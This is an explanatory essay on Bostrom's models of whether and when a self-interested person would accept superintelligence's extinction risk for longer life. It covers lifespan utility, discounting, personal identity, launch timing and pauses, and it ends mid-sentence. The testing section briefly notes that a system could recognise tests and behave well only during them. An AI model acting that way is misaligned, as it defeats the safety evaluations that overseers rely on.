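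Nobody yet knows what a treatment for ageing would cost. A pill would be far easier to provide for eight billion people than a gene therapy that doctors had to deliver to every organ. Governments would have a financial reason to pay for treatment. Amodei expects that American pensions and public health insurance would become much easier to fund if old people were fit enough to work. Poor countries could make the same saving, but only if they could first afford the treatment.

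Delay would be hardest on the old. A man in his late eighties with a life expectancy of six years would have a 43% chance of living to receive the medicine if it arrived five years after a launch, and a 19% chance if it took ten. His real chances would be lower, since his risk of dying rises each year. A 50% extinction risk at the launch would reduce the two figures to 22% and 9%. If he did receive the medicine, he might need doctors to repair his body as well as stop it from ageing further. Bostrom imagines a cure for Alzheimer's disease that regrows lost neurons, whereas Amodei expects medicine to prevent the disease but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

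## Are a thousand more years worth that much to one person?

The calculations so far have mostly counted every year of life equally, but few people seem to value their lives that way. Suppose somebody offers the woman of forty a coin flip that doubles her remaining 40 years to 80 on heads and kills her at once on tails. The flip leaves her expected remaining life at 40 years, so she would be indifferent if she cared only about expected years. Bostrom thinks few people would take this bet, and that people might refuse it even if heads also brought an extra year of life or $10,000.

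Economists describe this reluctance with concave utility. Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone, and it is concave over lifespan if each added year is worth less than the one before. In that case, the 40 years the woman would lose on tails are worth more to her than the 40 she would gain on heads.

Research on the subject mostly uses one of two formulas. The power form is

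u(x) = x^a

where x is the number of years and the exponent a usually lies between 0 and 1. At an exponent of 1 all years count equally, and the lower the exponent, the faster the value of added years falls. The exponential form is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx)

where e is about 2.718 and k is a positive constant. Here utility never rises above 1, however long the life. The power form has no such ceiling.

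Bostrom mainly uses the power form, with exponents from 0.65 to 0.85 and a middle value of 0.74. At 0.74, the coin flip is worth as much to the woman as 31 guaranteed years. She would accept it only if heads had at least a 60% chance, or if heads gave her about 102 years instead of 80.

### Measuring the value of added years

Some of the earliest evidence came from patients with a choice much like the one in Bostrom's surgery comparison. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people whose lung cancer was still operable. Surgery could offer them a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but it carried a risk of immediate death that they were very reluctant to take. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival figures, radiotherapy came out as the better treatment for several patients.

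The power form implies that a person's attitude to risk depends only on proportions. Someone who finds 8 years for sure as good as an even chance of 20 years or immediate death should also find 80 years for sure as good as an even chance of 200 years or immediate death. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980), called this a constant proportional risk posture and found that people's stated preferences appeared consistent with it.

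Gambles are an imperfect measure of how people value extra years, because people don't always take probabilities at face value. In 1994 Stiggelbout and colleagues found that the median testicular cancer patient was indifferent between a certain 4 years of good health and a 50% chance of 10 years with a 50% chance of death. If that patient took the odds as stated, the answer implies an exponent of about 0.76. But as Bleichrodt and Pinto explain in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (2005), a patient who treated the 50% chance as if it were 40% would give the same answer while valuing all ten years equally.

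Bleichrodt and Pinto designed their own questions to avoid this problem. They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having symptoms that were equally likely to mean disease A or disease B. One treatment would give a student 55 more years under A and none under B. The other would give 45 years under A and some number of years under B, and the student said what number would make the two treatments equally attractive. The median answer was 2.3 years. The researchers then replaced the zero with each student's answer and asked again, for six rounds in all.

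In every round the student accepted the same ten-year loss under A, so each step up the scale under B must have been worth the same to them. The median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. The steps grow longer, so the first 2.3 years were worth about as much as the last 5.3. About 59% of the students had concave utility, while 27% valued the years equally. A second group of 32 students answered similar questions about years with back pain or migraine, and at least three-quarters of them had concave utility. The average exponents were 0.74 for good health, 0.81 for back pain and 0.75 for migraine, and the differences were not statistically significant.

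Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, used a much larger sample of nearly 1,300 people from the Spanish public. One group said how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. The researchers used these answers to predict how a separate group would choose between ten-year futures that mixed illness and health. When they counted every year equally, their predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of the 41 states. When they used the power form with an exponent of 0.65, that number fell to 9. The exponential form did only slightly better than counting every year equally. The researchers reported the same exponent when they published the study in 2006.

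More recent work suggests that the exponent may be lower still. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* (2018) describes an online survey in which 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 choices between two futures, one of them longer but with health problems. The best-fitting exponent was about 0.42 overall, but it was 0.40 when the questions gave lifespans in days and 0.65 when they gave them in years. People's preferences are probably not very settled if they change this much with the unit of time.

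### Break-even risks with unequal years

If dying at the launch has a utility of zero, launching is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400^a > 40^a. The break-even risk is therefore

1 − (40 / 1,400)^a

An exponent of 0.74 gives a break-even risk of 93%, and even an exponent of 0.42 gives 77%. The formula also works when 40 and 1,400 are average lifespans, provided the risk of death is constant over time, because variation around the average then lowers the value of both lifespans in the same proportion.

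Discounting later years has a much larger effect. Bostrom's models already include the chance of dying before the later years arrive, so he excludes that common reason for discounting. That leaves pure time preference, caring less about something only because it is further away. With a mortality hazard m and a discount rate r, a person's expected discounted years are 1 / (m + r). At a rate of 3%, the ordinary 40 years are worth 18 and the 1,400 years are worth 33, so the long life is worth 1.8 times as much as the ordinary one instead of 35 times.

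The table combines the two effects by applying the exponent to the discounted totals, as Bostrom's models do.

| Discount rate | All years equal (a = 1) | a = 0.85 | a = 0.74 | a = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| 3% | 44% | 39% | 35% | 32% |
| 5% | 32% | 28% | 25% | 22% |

Without discounting, the break-even risk is at least 90% whichever exponent is used. A 3% discount rate cuts it to 44%, even for someone who isn't risk-averse about their lifespan. At that rate, someone who shared Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about a 50% extinction risk would refuse the launch. Someone who put the risk at 5% would accept the launch in every case in the table.

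Discounting also makes the length of the new life much less important. At 3%, living forever would be worth only 33 years, so 1,400 years is already close to the maximum. The break-even risk would be 30% if people lived to 150, as Amodei predicts, and 45% if they never died. The quality of the later years matters more. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise from 44% to 72%, and if it were ten times as good, to 94%. For a person who discounts this heavily, the main attraction of superintelligence is a better life over the next few decades.

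The values in the cells that combine a low exponent with a high discount rate are probably too low. Bleichrodt and Pinto say that their students' concave utility could come from discounting, from a declining value of added years, or from both. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say much the same about their results. Their questions involved no risk, so the exponent of 0.65 reflects both impatience and the declining value of each extra year. Applying that exponent and then discounting at 3% may count impatience twice.

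It is also doubtful that a prudent person would discount their own life at 3%. At that rate, the woman of forty would care only half as much about being alive at 63 as about being alive now. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that the date of an experience is in itself no reason to care about it less. People do discount, but not at a constant rate. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this, which would be absurd for any longer decision. Similarly, a rate that describes people's choices over the next few years may be far too high for the next few centuries.

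### From decades to centuries

None of these measurements covers a period close to 1,400 years. The median scale in the Barcelona experiments ended at about 25 years. The futures in the Spanish survey lasted ten years and differed only in the first year.

The choice of formula matters little over such short periods but a great deal over centuries. Bleichrodt and Pinto fitted both formulas to their students' answers and found that neither fitted significantly better. For years in good health, the average power curve has an exponent of 0.74, which gives a break-even risk of 93%. The average exponential curve is equivalent to discounting at roughly 4.5% a year, which gives about 34%. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore be acceptable under the power curve but not under the exponential one, even though both curves come from the same answers.

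The Spanish results favour the power form, and Bostrom chose it because it usually fits better. But a fit over ten or twenty years can't confirm that attitudes to risk stay proportional over spans of centuries. A person might treat 8 and 20 years the same way as 80 and 200, and still see little difference between 800 and 2,000.

Some formulas rule out nearly every gamble of this kind. If utility is the logarithm of a person's remaining years, immediate death has a utility of minus infinity, and no prize could justify even the smallest risk of it. Bleichrodt and Pinto excluded this formula because people do accept some risk of death. The break-even risk depends heavily on how death is scored, and the mathematics doesn't settle which way is right. The break-even risk is 27% if dying at the launch counts as having one day left, and 49% if it counts as having one year left. If the logarithm applies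 to a person's whole life, including the years already lived, a forty-year-old would have a total of 40 years if the launch kills them, 1,440 if it succeeds, and 80 without it. The break-even risk is then 81%.

A ceiling on utility can have a similar effect. If 40 more years would already give someone 95% of the most that any lifespan could be worth to them, they should never accept an extinction risk above 5%, even for eternal life. Whether anyone's utility has such a ceiling depends partly on what makes a long life worth living, which philosophers have debated for decades.

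### Would a very long life become tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. She has been 42 for three hundred years because her father tried an elixir of life on her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and eventually she refuses another dose and dies.

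Williams distinguished desires that people have only on the assumption that they will be alive, such as wanting to eat, from categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or bring up a child. Categorical desires give a person a reason to go on living, so he thought a death that frustrates them is bad for that person. But he also thought that nobody's categorical desires could last forever. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a person like her will eventually have happened, and if it keeps changing, it's unclear why she should now look forward to the life of the person she will become.

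The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as doing something once to prove that one can, but argued that people can keep returning to others, including good food, sex, music and prayer, without tiring of them if they space them out. He also pointed out that people's characters change a great deal during ordinary lives, and that they usually still see their future as their own if the changes grow out of their experiences and choices. He saw no reason why this should be different in an endless life.

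Fischer's reply seems to show that endless boredom isn't inevitable, although nobody has lived long enough to test it. Williams's argument also has limited bearing on Bostrom's gamble, because the gamble offers a long life that people could end. If the woman of forty lost all interest in living after three hundred years, she could choose to die, as Elina did, and the break-even risk without discounting would still be 85%. Tedium would undermine the case for launching only if it set in much earlier, or if people could not choose to stop.

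### Is about seventy years enough?

The view that a human life is complete after a normal span is more damaging to the personal case. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer does not make a person significantly better off, just as pouring more into a full cup adds nothing. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which is about fairness between people and gives those who would otherwise die before the normal age a stronger claim to treatment. If people normally lived to 500, their fair innings would presumably rise to 500 as well, but the full cup would stay at about seventy.

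The full cup view, taken strictly, reverses the result for most younger people. Suppose that without superintelligence the woman of forty would live through 28 of the 30 years before she turns seventy, and that after a safe launch she would live through nearly all 30. If years after seventy are worth nothing, her break-even risk is only about 6%. The man in his late eighties has nothing to gain or lose under this view, however large the risk.

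A weaker version of the view lowers the break-even risk much less. If the woman counts each year after seventy as worth a tenth of an earlier one, her break-even risk goes back up to about 82%, because she could expect well over a thousand of those years. If she counts them at a hundredth, it is about 35%. So the view gives people a reason to refuse a high risk only if they value later years at almost nothing. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, her break-even risk would be about 53% even under the strict version, because the years before seventy would also be better.

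Bostrom argues that the full cup view appeals to people largely because they confuse age with the things that now come with it. Old people today often face illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of their friends, so it would be unsurprising if they had little desire for more years like that. If medicine restored their health and their friends also lived on, he sees no reason why further years should be worth less just because they had already lived seventy. He adds that many very old people want to go on living even now, and cites a study in which most hospital patients over eighty were unwilling to give up more than one month of a year of life for better health.

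This is a good answer to anyone who thinks seventy years are enough because of what old age is like. It doesn't refute someone who would feel that seventy years were enough even if they stayed young and healthy. On the self-interested view, that person's preferences determine what the extra years are worth, so they have little reason to accept a dangerous launch to live longer. The answer also depends on medicine restoring youth. If a treatment only prolonged frailty, the full cup view would be much stronger.

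### Would the person in a thousand years be you?

Williams's worry about changing character applies even to someone who is never bored. A woman who lives for a thousand years might eventually share almost no memories, beliefs or aims with the person who chose to launch the AI. It is then unclear how much that person, when choosing, should count the later woman's happiness as a benefit to herself.

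The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. Such connections include remembering one's past, carrying out earlier intentions and keeping the same beliefs and character. They come in degrees and usually weaken with time. Parfit thought it was not irrational to care less about one's distant future because these connections will be weaker, though he thought it irrational to do so merely because that future is distant.

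This gives discounting a better justification than impatience does. If the woman's concern for her future self halved every 50 years as her connections to it faded, she would in effect have a discount rate of about 1.4%, and her break-even risk would be 62%. If it halved every ten years, her break-even risk would be 26%. Halving every ten years seems far too fast for most people, who plan for retirement and would be horrified to learn that they will be in agony at seventy. But no study of ordinary lives can show how quickly connections would fade over a thousand years. Rejuvenated brains might keep memories better than ageing ones do, or they might gradually replace nearly all their memories.

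The philosopher Jeff McMahan reached a similar conclusion in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), although he thinks that a person survives as long as enough of their brain continues to support consciousness. He imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would cure them and give them a long, happy life, but it would also erase all their memories and radically change their personality. McMahan expects many people to doubt that they should take it, even though, on his view, the patient who wakes up would be the same person. He concludes that the strength of a person's self-interest in a future good depends both on how good it is and on how closely they are connected to the self who will enjoy it.

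A thousand-year life would change a person gradually, which makes the changes easier to accept than those of McMahan's cure. Each decade would be closely connected to the next, and Parfit thought that this chain of overlapping connections matters as well as the direct ones. Someone who cares mainly about the chain has little reason to discount the later centuries, but someone who cares mainly about direct connections should discount them heavily, because gradual change can leave a person as different from who they are now as sudden change can.

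For some patients, the question would arise at the start of the long life. Even if superintelligence could regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, the new neurons might not restore the old memories. A patient who had lost most of their memories could wake up healthy, with centuries ahead, in much the same position as McMahan's twenty-year-old after the cure.

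## When would a self-interested person want superintelligence to arrive?

In the simplest model, launching superintelligence today is better for a self-interested person than never launching it, as long as the extinction risk is below 97%. But few people want to rule it out forever. Bostrom reads even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, as favouring building superintelligence after a very long delay. A self-interested person therefore has to choose a date. An earlier launch is more likely to kill them, but the longer they wait, the more likely they are to die of something else first.

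### The best date to launch

Bostrom's timing model keeps the simple model's two mortality hazards, m0 before launch (2.5% a year) and m1 after a successful launch (1 in 1,400 a year). The extinction risk of a launch today is p0. Safety work shrinks the remaining risk at a steady rate r, so the risk of a launch after t years is p0 × e^(−rt). If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, r is about 0.105.

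If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

more years. The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow.

In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching today gives 700 expected years of life. Launching after 9.4 years gives about 910, because the risk would be down to 19%, although a fifth of the population would have died in the meantime. Launching after 30 years gives only about 670. By then the risk would be 2%, but more than half of the population would have died.

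The best date comes when waiting a little longer stops paying. If the current risk is p, another year of safety work removes about r × p of it. The person also lives through the extra year, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or m1. Against this, they have a chance m0 of dying during the year, which matters only if they would have survived the launch, and the chance of that is 1 − p. The gain and the loss are equal when rp + m1 = m0(1 − p), and solving for p gives

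p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The launch threshold is the extinction risk below which waiting longer for more safety is no longer worthwhile. It doesn't depend on the starting risk p0. With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 19%, so a population that starts at a 50% risk waits 9.4 years before launching and one that starts at 99% waits 15.9 years. A population that starts at 5% launches at once.

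If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula becomes (m0 − m1) / m0, so the launch threshold equals the 97% break-even risk. The table shows how quickly the threshold falls when safety work helps.

| Yearly reduction in extinction risk | Launch threshold | Best wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
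| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety both favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people die during each year of waiting while the risk barely falls. If it is fast, the risk falls to the threshold for launching within a year or two. With an initial risk of 50%, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when safety improves by 7% or 8% a year. If safety improves by less than about 2.3% a year, it is best to launch immediately.

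In the model, people launch early both when safety progress is fast and when it is slow, but they accept a risk of about 1% in the first case and 50% in the second. A self-interested person who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless therefore has less reason to wait than one who thinks it is going well, unless the risk is above even the slow-progress threshold. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so the most influential number in the model is a guess. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific figures.

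Bostrom's published table of waiting times also contains a mistake. For safety progress of 1% a year, it lists a best wait of 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%, but the formula gives 31.4 years for 95%. The neighbouring entries agree with the formula, so this looks like a copying slip, and it doesn't affect his conclusions. A reader who reprogrammed the model reported an error in this table, but the LessWrong copy, still labelled "Version 1.0", has the old figure.

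The same reader worried that people who followed the model would never launch. If the living always have about 40 years left, a calculation that favours a three-year wait today might favour another next year, and so on. This doesn't happen, because the threshold applies to the current risk. After a year of safety work, the risk would be lower and the remaining wait would be two years. If safety work stalled, the threshold would jump to 97%.

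This reader's stronger criticism was that the answer changes a lot if people care even slightly about anyone else. Suppose they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the extinction risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so a long extra delay shortens it by fairly little.

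### How many people die during a delay?

The model probably overstates how much people lose by waiting. It assumes that the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying every year, starting now, which implies about 40 more years of life. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. The average person may have 40 years left and still be very unlikely to die in the next ten, because most deaths happen in old age.

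The balance between gain and loss depends on the death rate at the time, so the formula still works if m0 is the current rate. At a death rate of 0.8%, the launch threshold for 10% safety progress is about 6%, a third of the original figure. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best time to launch would come before the risk fell to 6%. The wait would still be several years longer than 9.4 years. Bostrom considers a change in death rates around the time AGI arrives, but not this gradual rise, which would lengthen many of the waits in his tables.

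### Impatience and a better life after launch

With a discount rate ρ, and with life after launch allowed to be better than life now, Bostrom's formula for the threshold can be rewritten as

launch threshold = break-even risk × (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

The break-even risk is calculated for the same discount rate and quality of life. At a 3% discount rate, for example, it is the 44% found earlier. The fraction measures how strong the reasons to hurry (death and impatience) are relative to the pace of safety work. The table assumes a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year.

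| Assumptions | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, later life as good as now | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting, as good as now | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, infinitely good | 34% | 3.6 years |

The last row gives the upper limit. However good the later life is, the break-even risk can't exceed 100%, so the launch threshold can't exceed (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r). Even someone offered eternal bliss should wait while the risk is above 34%, because another year of safety work still improves their chances of living to receive it by more than they lose from the delay. Without discounting, the limit is 19.2%, barely above the 18.6% for an ordinary life of 1,400 years. When safety is improving, an even better or longer life therefore does little to justify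 a more dangerous launch.

Discounting the future can favor either a later or an earlier launch. If life after launch is no better than life now, an impatient person cares less about the extra centuries and waits longer. If life after launch is twice as good, a 3% discount rate raises the threshold from 19% to 25%, because an impatient person doesn't want to spend another decade in the worse life.

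Concave utility makes people more cautious. With later life twice as good, a 3% discount rate and an exponent of 0.74, the best wait in the example is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21%. Concave utility can also produce oddly short delays, because the power curve is infinitely steep at zero, which makes immediate death especially bad and a few more guaranteed days very valuable. With a 20% risk and safety improving by only 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a best wait of 3.1 days. That delay barely improves safety, and a person who included the years they had already lived in the utility calculation would have no reason for it.

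### The choice for humanity

Binder's 2021 model reaches a similar rule with fewer assumptions. It treats success as so valuable that only the chance of reaching it matters. If d is the yearly risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first, the best launch comes when the extinction risk is

p = d / (d + r)

This is the same as Bostrom's limit for an infinite prize without discounting, except that d is the chance of humanity dying out rather than of one person dying. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10%, the threshold is about 1%. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch once the risk fell to about 9%, and the average mortal person would launch at about 19%.

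These differences lie behind Binder's warning that sharing safety techniques could backfire. A technique that cut the risk from 25% to 10% would lead a self-interested person to launch immediately, though the launch would still be much too dangerous from humanity's point of view. Without the technique, if safety had kept improving steadily, the same person would have launched a little later, at a risk of 19%. The technique therefore makes matters worse only if someone could have stopped them in the extra time.

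### Pausing once AGI exists

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by modelling the time until AGI exists separately from any pause before its full deployment. He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the real system, limit what it can do while they test it, and use it to help with the work. Progress would later slow as they solve the easier problems.

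In his main scenarios, Bostrom assumes that a pause reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. At these rates, a 50% risk would fall to 26% after 1.3 years. The best pauses in his table are often exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years long, which are the points where he assumes that progress slows. A recommendation to pause for about a year therefore follows largely from the assumption that fast progress lasts about a year.

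Because of this early burst, hurrying towards AGI brings the greatest gains in safety sooner, which is why Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the extinction risk is 50% now, and that without hurrying, AGI would arrive in ten years, with safety improving by 5% a year until then. The table compares the average person's expected years of life, counting all years equally and using his rates for the pause.

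| | Launch as soon as AGI exists | Launch after a 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives now | 700 years | 1,002 years |
| AGI arrives in ten years | 773 years | 900 years |

Reaching AGI sooner adds about 100 years if a pause follows, but subtracts about 70 if it doesn't. The case for speed therefore depends on confidence that somebody will pause, and on the early burst of safety progress being as large after rushed development as after ten more years of preparation. Bostrom finds such a burst plausible but doesn't measure it, and researchers who had spent less time preparing might learn less from the finished system. In this example, the forty-year-old woman would have no reason to hurry towards AGI if the burst never came.

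If AI systems just short of AGI raised death rates, as Bostrom fears, the best pause would be shorter. But the effect is fairly modest when he doubles the death rate during the pause. If AGI is available now with a 50% risk, the best pause remains 1.3 years.

### Testing before launch

Safety research can also reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this by supposing that nobody knows the initial risk, which could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails the test equals its risk of causing extinction, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

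At the start, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. It falls to 40% by the first test, which comes after about ten weeks at the fastest rate of progress. Updating on the result with Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 24% if the system passes and raises it to 64% if it fails. One result therefore provides quite a lot of evidence about whether a system is terrible, but little about whether a decent system has a risk of 10% or 20%.

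With tests, people can launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let people launch sooner. Testing increases utility in both scenarios, as the model measures it, but the gain is never more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to how rare and insensitive he made the tests.

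Real tests might be more precise than the model's, but they might also be more misleading. The model treats each test as independent, so a dangerous system will almost certainly fail one eventually. But a system that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass every one. Bostrom himself worries about the people in charge, since testing is useless if they would launch regardless of the results.

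### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or into the military if the rules exempted national security. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous concentration of power, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

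He also worries about campaigns for a pause. If activists warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people may ignore later warnings. The campaigns could also radicalise some of their supporters, provoke the AI companies into playing down the risks, or convince governments that the technology is worth racing for.

One LessWrong reader dismissed most of this list as straw men. They conceded that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to. Several of the worries are weak because they would apply to a campaign for almost any strict safety rule. The list is also one-sided, since Bostrom mentions only briefly that calls for a pause might bring more money for safety research or encourage governments to prepare.

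The worries about hardware and secret projects are more serious, because these could slow safety progress as well as delay the benefits. If a badly designed pause cut safety progress from 10% to 1% a year, the launch threshold (the risk below which a self-interested person would launch immediately) would rise from 19% to 69%. Someone facing a 50% risk would then rather launch immediately than accept the pause, but would want to wait 9.4 years if safety work continued at full speed.

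Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause in the example. Even so, a pause of 0.3 years would raise life expectancy from 700 to about 905 years if AGI arrived now, provided he is right about the early burst of safety progress. A longer pause would require rivals or governments to agree, which would reintroduce many of the dangers he lists. For the United States and China, he suggests a limited agreement to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

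### What one person can change

Hardly anyone can choose when superintelligence is launched. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, born in 2001 and living in the United States, ran many simulations of the future to try to estimate their own prospects. The simulations took the arrival date of AGI from a forecasting site's estimates, with a median of 2034, and the yearly risk of ordinary death from American life tables. The writer used their own pessimistic estimate of the risk from AI and assumed an 80% chance that survivors would eventually see a cure for ageing, which would take five years on average.

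In 10% of the simulations the writer died before AGI arrived, in 35% AI killed them, and in 43% they lived to see ageing solved. In most of the rest they survived AGI but nobody ever solved ageing. With a later arrival date and a risk that started at 15% and fell over time, the chance that AI would kill them was only a few per cent. The results therefore depend heavily on the writer's guesses, including the 80%, which they admitted choosing without much thought.

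On these figures, this person still has little to gain from faster AI. If AGI arrived immediately with no added danger, they would avoid the 10% chance of dying before it came, and their chance of seeing ageing solved would rise from 43% to about 48%. If AGI arrived on the original schedule but was completely safe, that chance would rise to about 70%.

At the young adult death rate that Bostrom uses for life after a launch, a person has less than a 0.1% chance of dying during a one-year delay to AGI. In this model, the risk that AGI kills them if they live to see it is about 39%. Cutting that risk by even a hundredth of its size, or about 0.4 percentage points, would outweigh the risk from the delay several times over. Older people have more to lose from waiting.

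The writer concluded that working on AI safety and living healthily would be better choices than speeding up AI, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. They guessed that one person's safety work might reduce the probability of extinction by a few millionths, and that living healthily and avoiding danger might raise that person's own chance of living to see AGI by about one percentage point. By these guesses, healthy living helps the person's own survival thousands of times as much as safety work does. Safety work does far more for everyone else, because reducing the extinction risk by one millionth saves, on average, about 8,000 of the people now alive.

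## How do economists weigh longer lives against extinction?

Bostrom allows for life after a launch to be better than life now, but he has to assume how much better, such as twice or ten times as good. Economists use what people pay to avoid dying to estimate how much money a year of life is worth. They can then measure the benefits of richer and longer lives on the same scale and weigh both against the risk of extinction.

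### The price of a year of life

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worth the cost. For a forty-year-old who might live another forty years, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption of goods and services is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A year is worth more than a person spends in it because the first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, which people value far above their price.

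Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, worked out how this price changes as people get richer. They took the utility of a year of life to be

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption, b is a constant and death has a utility of zero. The number γ, called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is about money, unlike the exponent used earlier for added years of life. When γ is 1, the formula becomes b + log c. Dividing the utility of a year by the value of extra consumption gives the price of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption:

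v(c) = b × c^(γ−1) − 1 / (γ−1)

If γ is 2 and the average American's consumption is set to 1, then b must be 7 for v to equal 6, which gives v(c) = 7c − 1. Someone who consumes twice as much would value a year of life at 13 times their own annual consumption, which is more than four times the average American's value in dollars. To avoid a 1% chance of losing a year of life, the average American would give up 6% of a year's consumption, and the richer person would give up 13% of theirs.

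A third car adds little to the life of someone who already has two, but another year of life adds as much time as the last one did, so richer people should spend a larger share of their income on safety. Hall and Jones think this is a good reason for Americans to have raised the share of resources they devote to health from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and they project a share above 30% by the middle of this century. The argument depends on medicine continuing to extend life. If nobody could live past 100, people would eventually have no more years to buy.

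### Growth with a yearly risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this reasoning to AI. He imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and has to decide how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but kills everyone with a yearly probability δ. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times what it was, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

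e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

As a simplification, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

A planner keeps running the AI as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where δ is the annual risk of extinction, v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g is the annual growth in consumption from AI. Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and v(c) is 6. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but gives everyone a 1% chance of losing the rest of their life, a loss equivalent to 6% of consumption, so the planner continues. The number of people and the discount rate affect both sides equally and cancel out. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops when v(c) reaches 10.

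How long the planner runs the AI depends almost entirely on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises so slowly that the planner runs it for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the cumulative risk is 2%.

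The answer is just as sensitive to the level of risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% of consumption from the start, and the planner would never switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. Jones says that he made up both the 1% and the 2%, so the model can't be used to recommend a policy. But it shows that people who agree about the dangers of AI could still disagree about whether to use it, because they value extra wealth differently.

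### Why longer lives change the answer

With γ at 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year only a sixth better. Living longer can keep adding to lifetime utility, limited only by discounting.

Jones's second model includes longer lives. Here AI carries a single risk of extinction at launch, as in Bostrom's model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future at 1%, after subtracting the birth rate. For γ = 2, a future with growth g and death rate m is then worth

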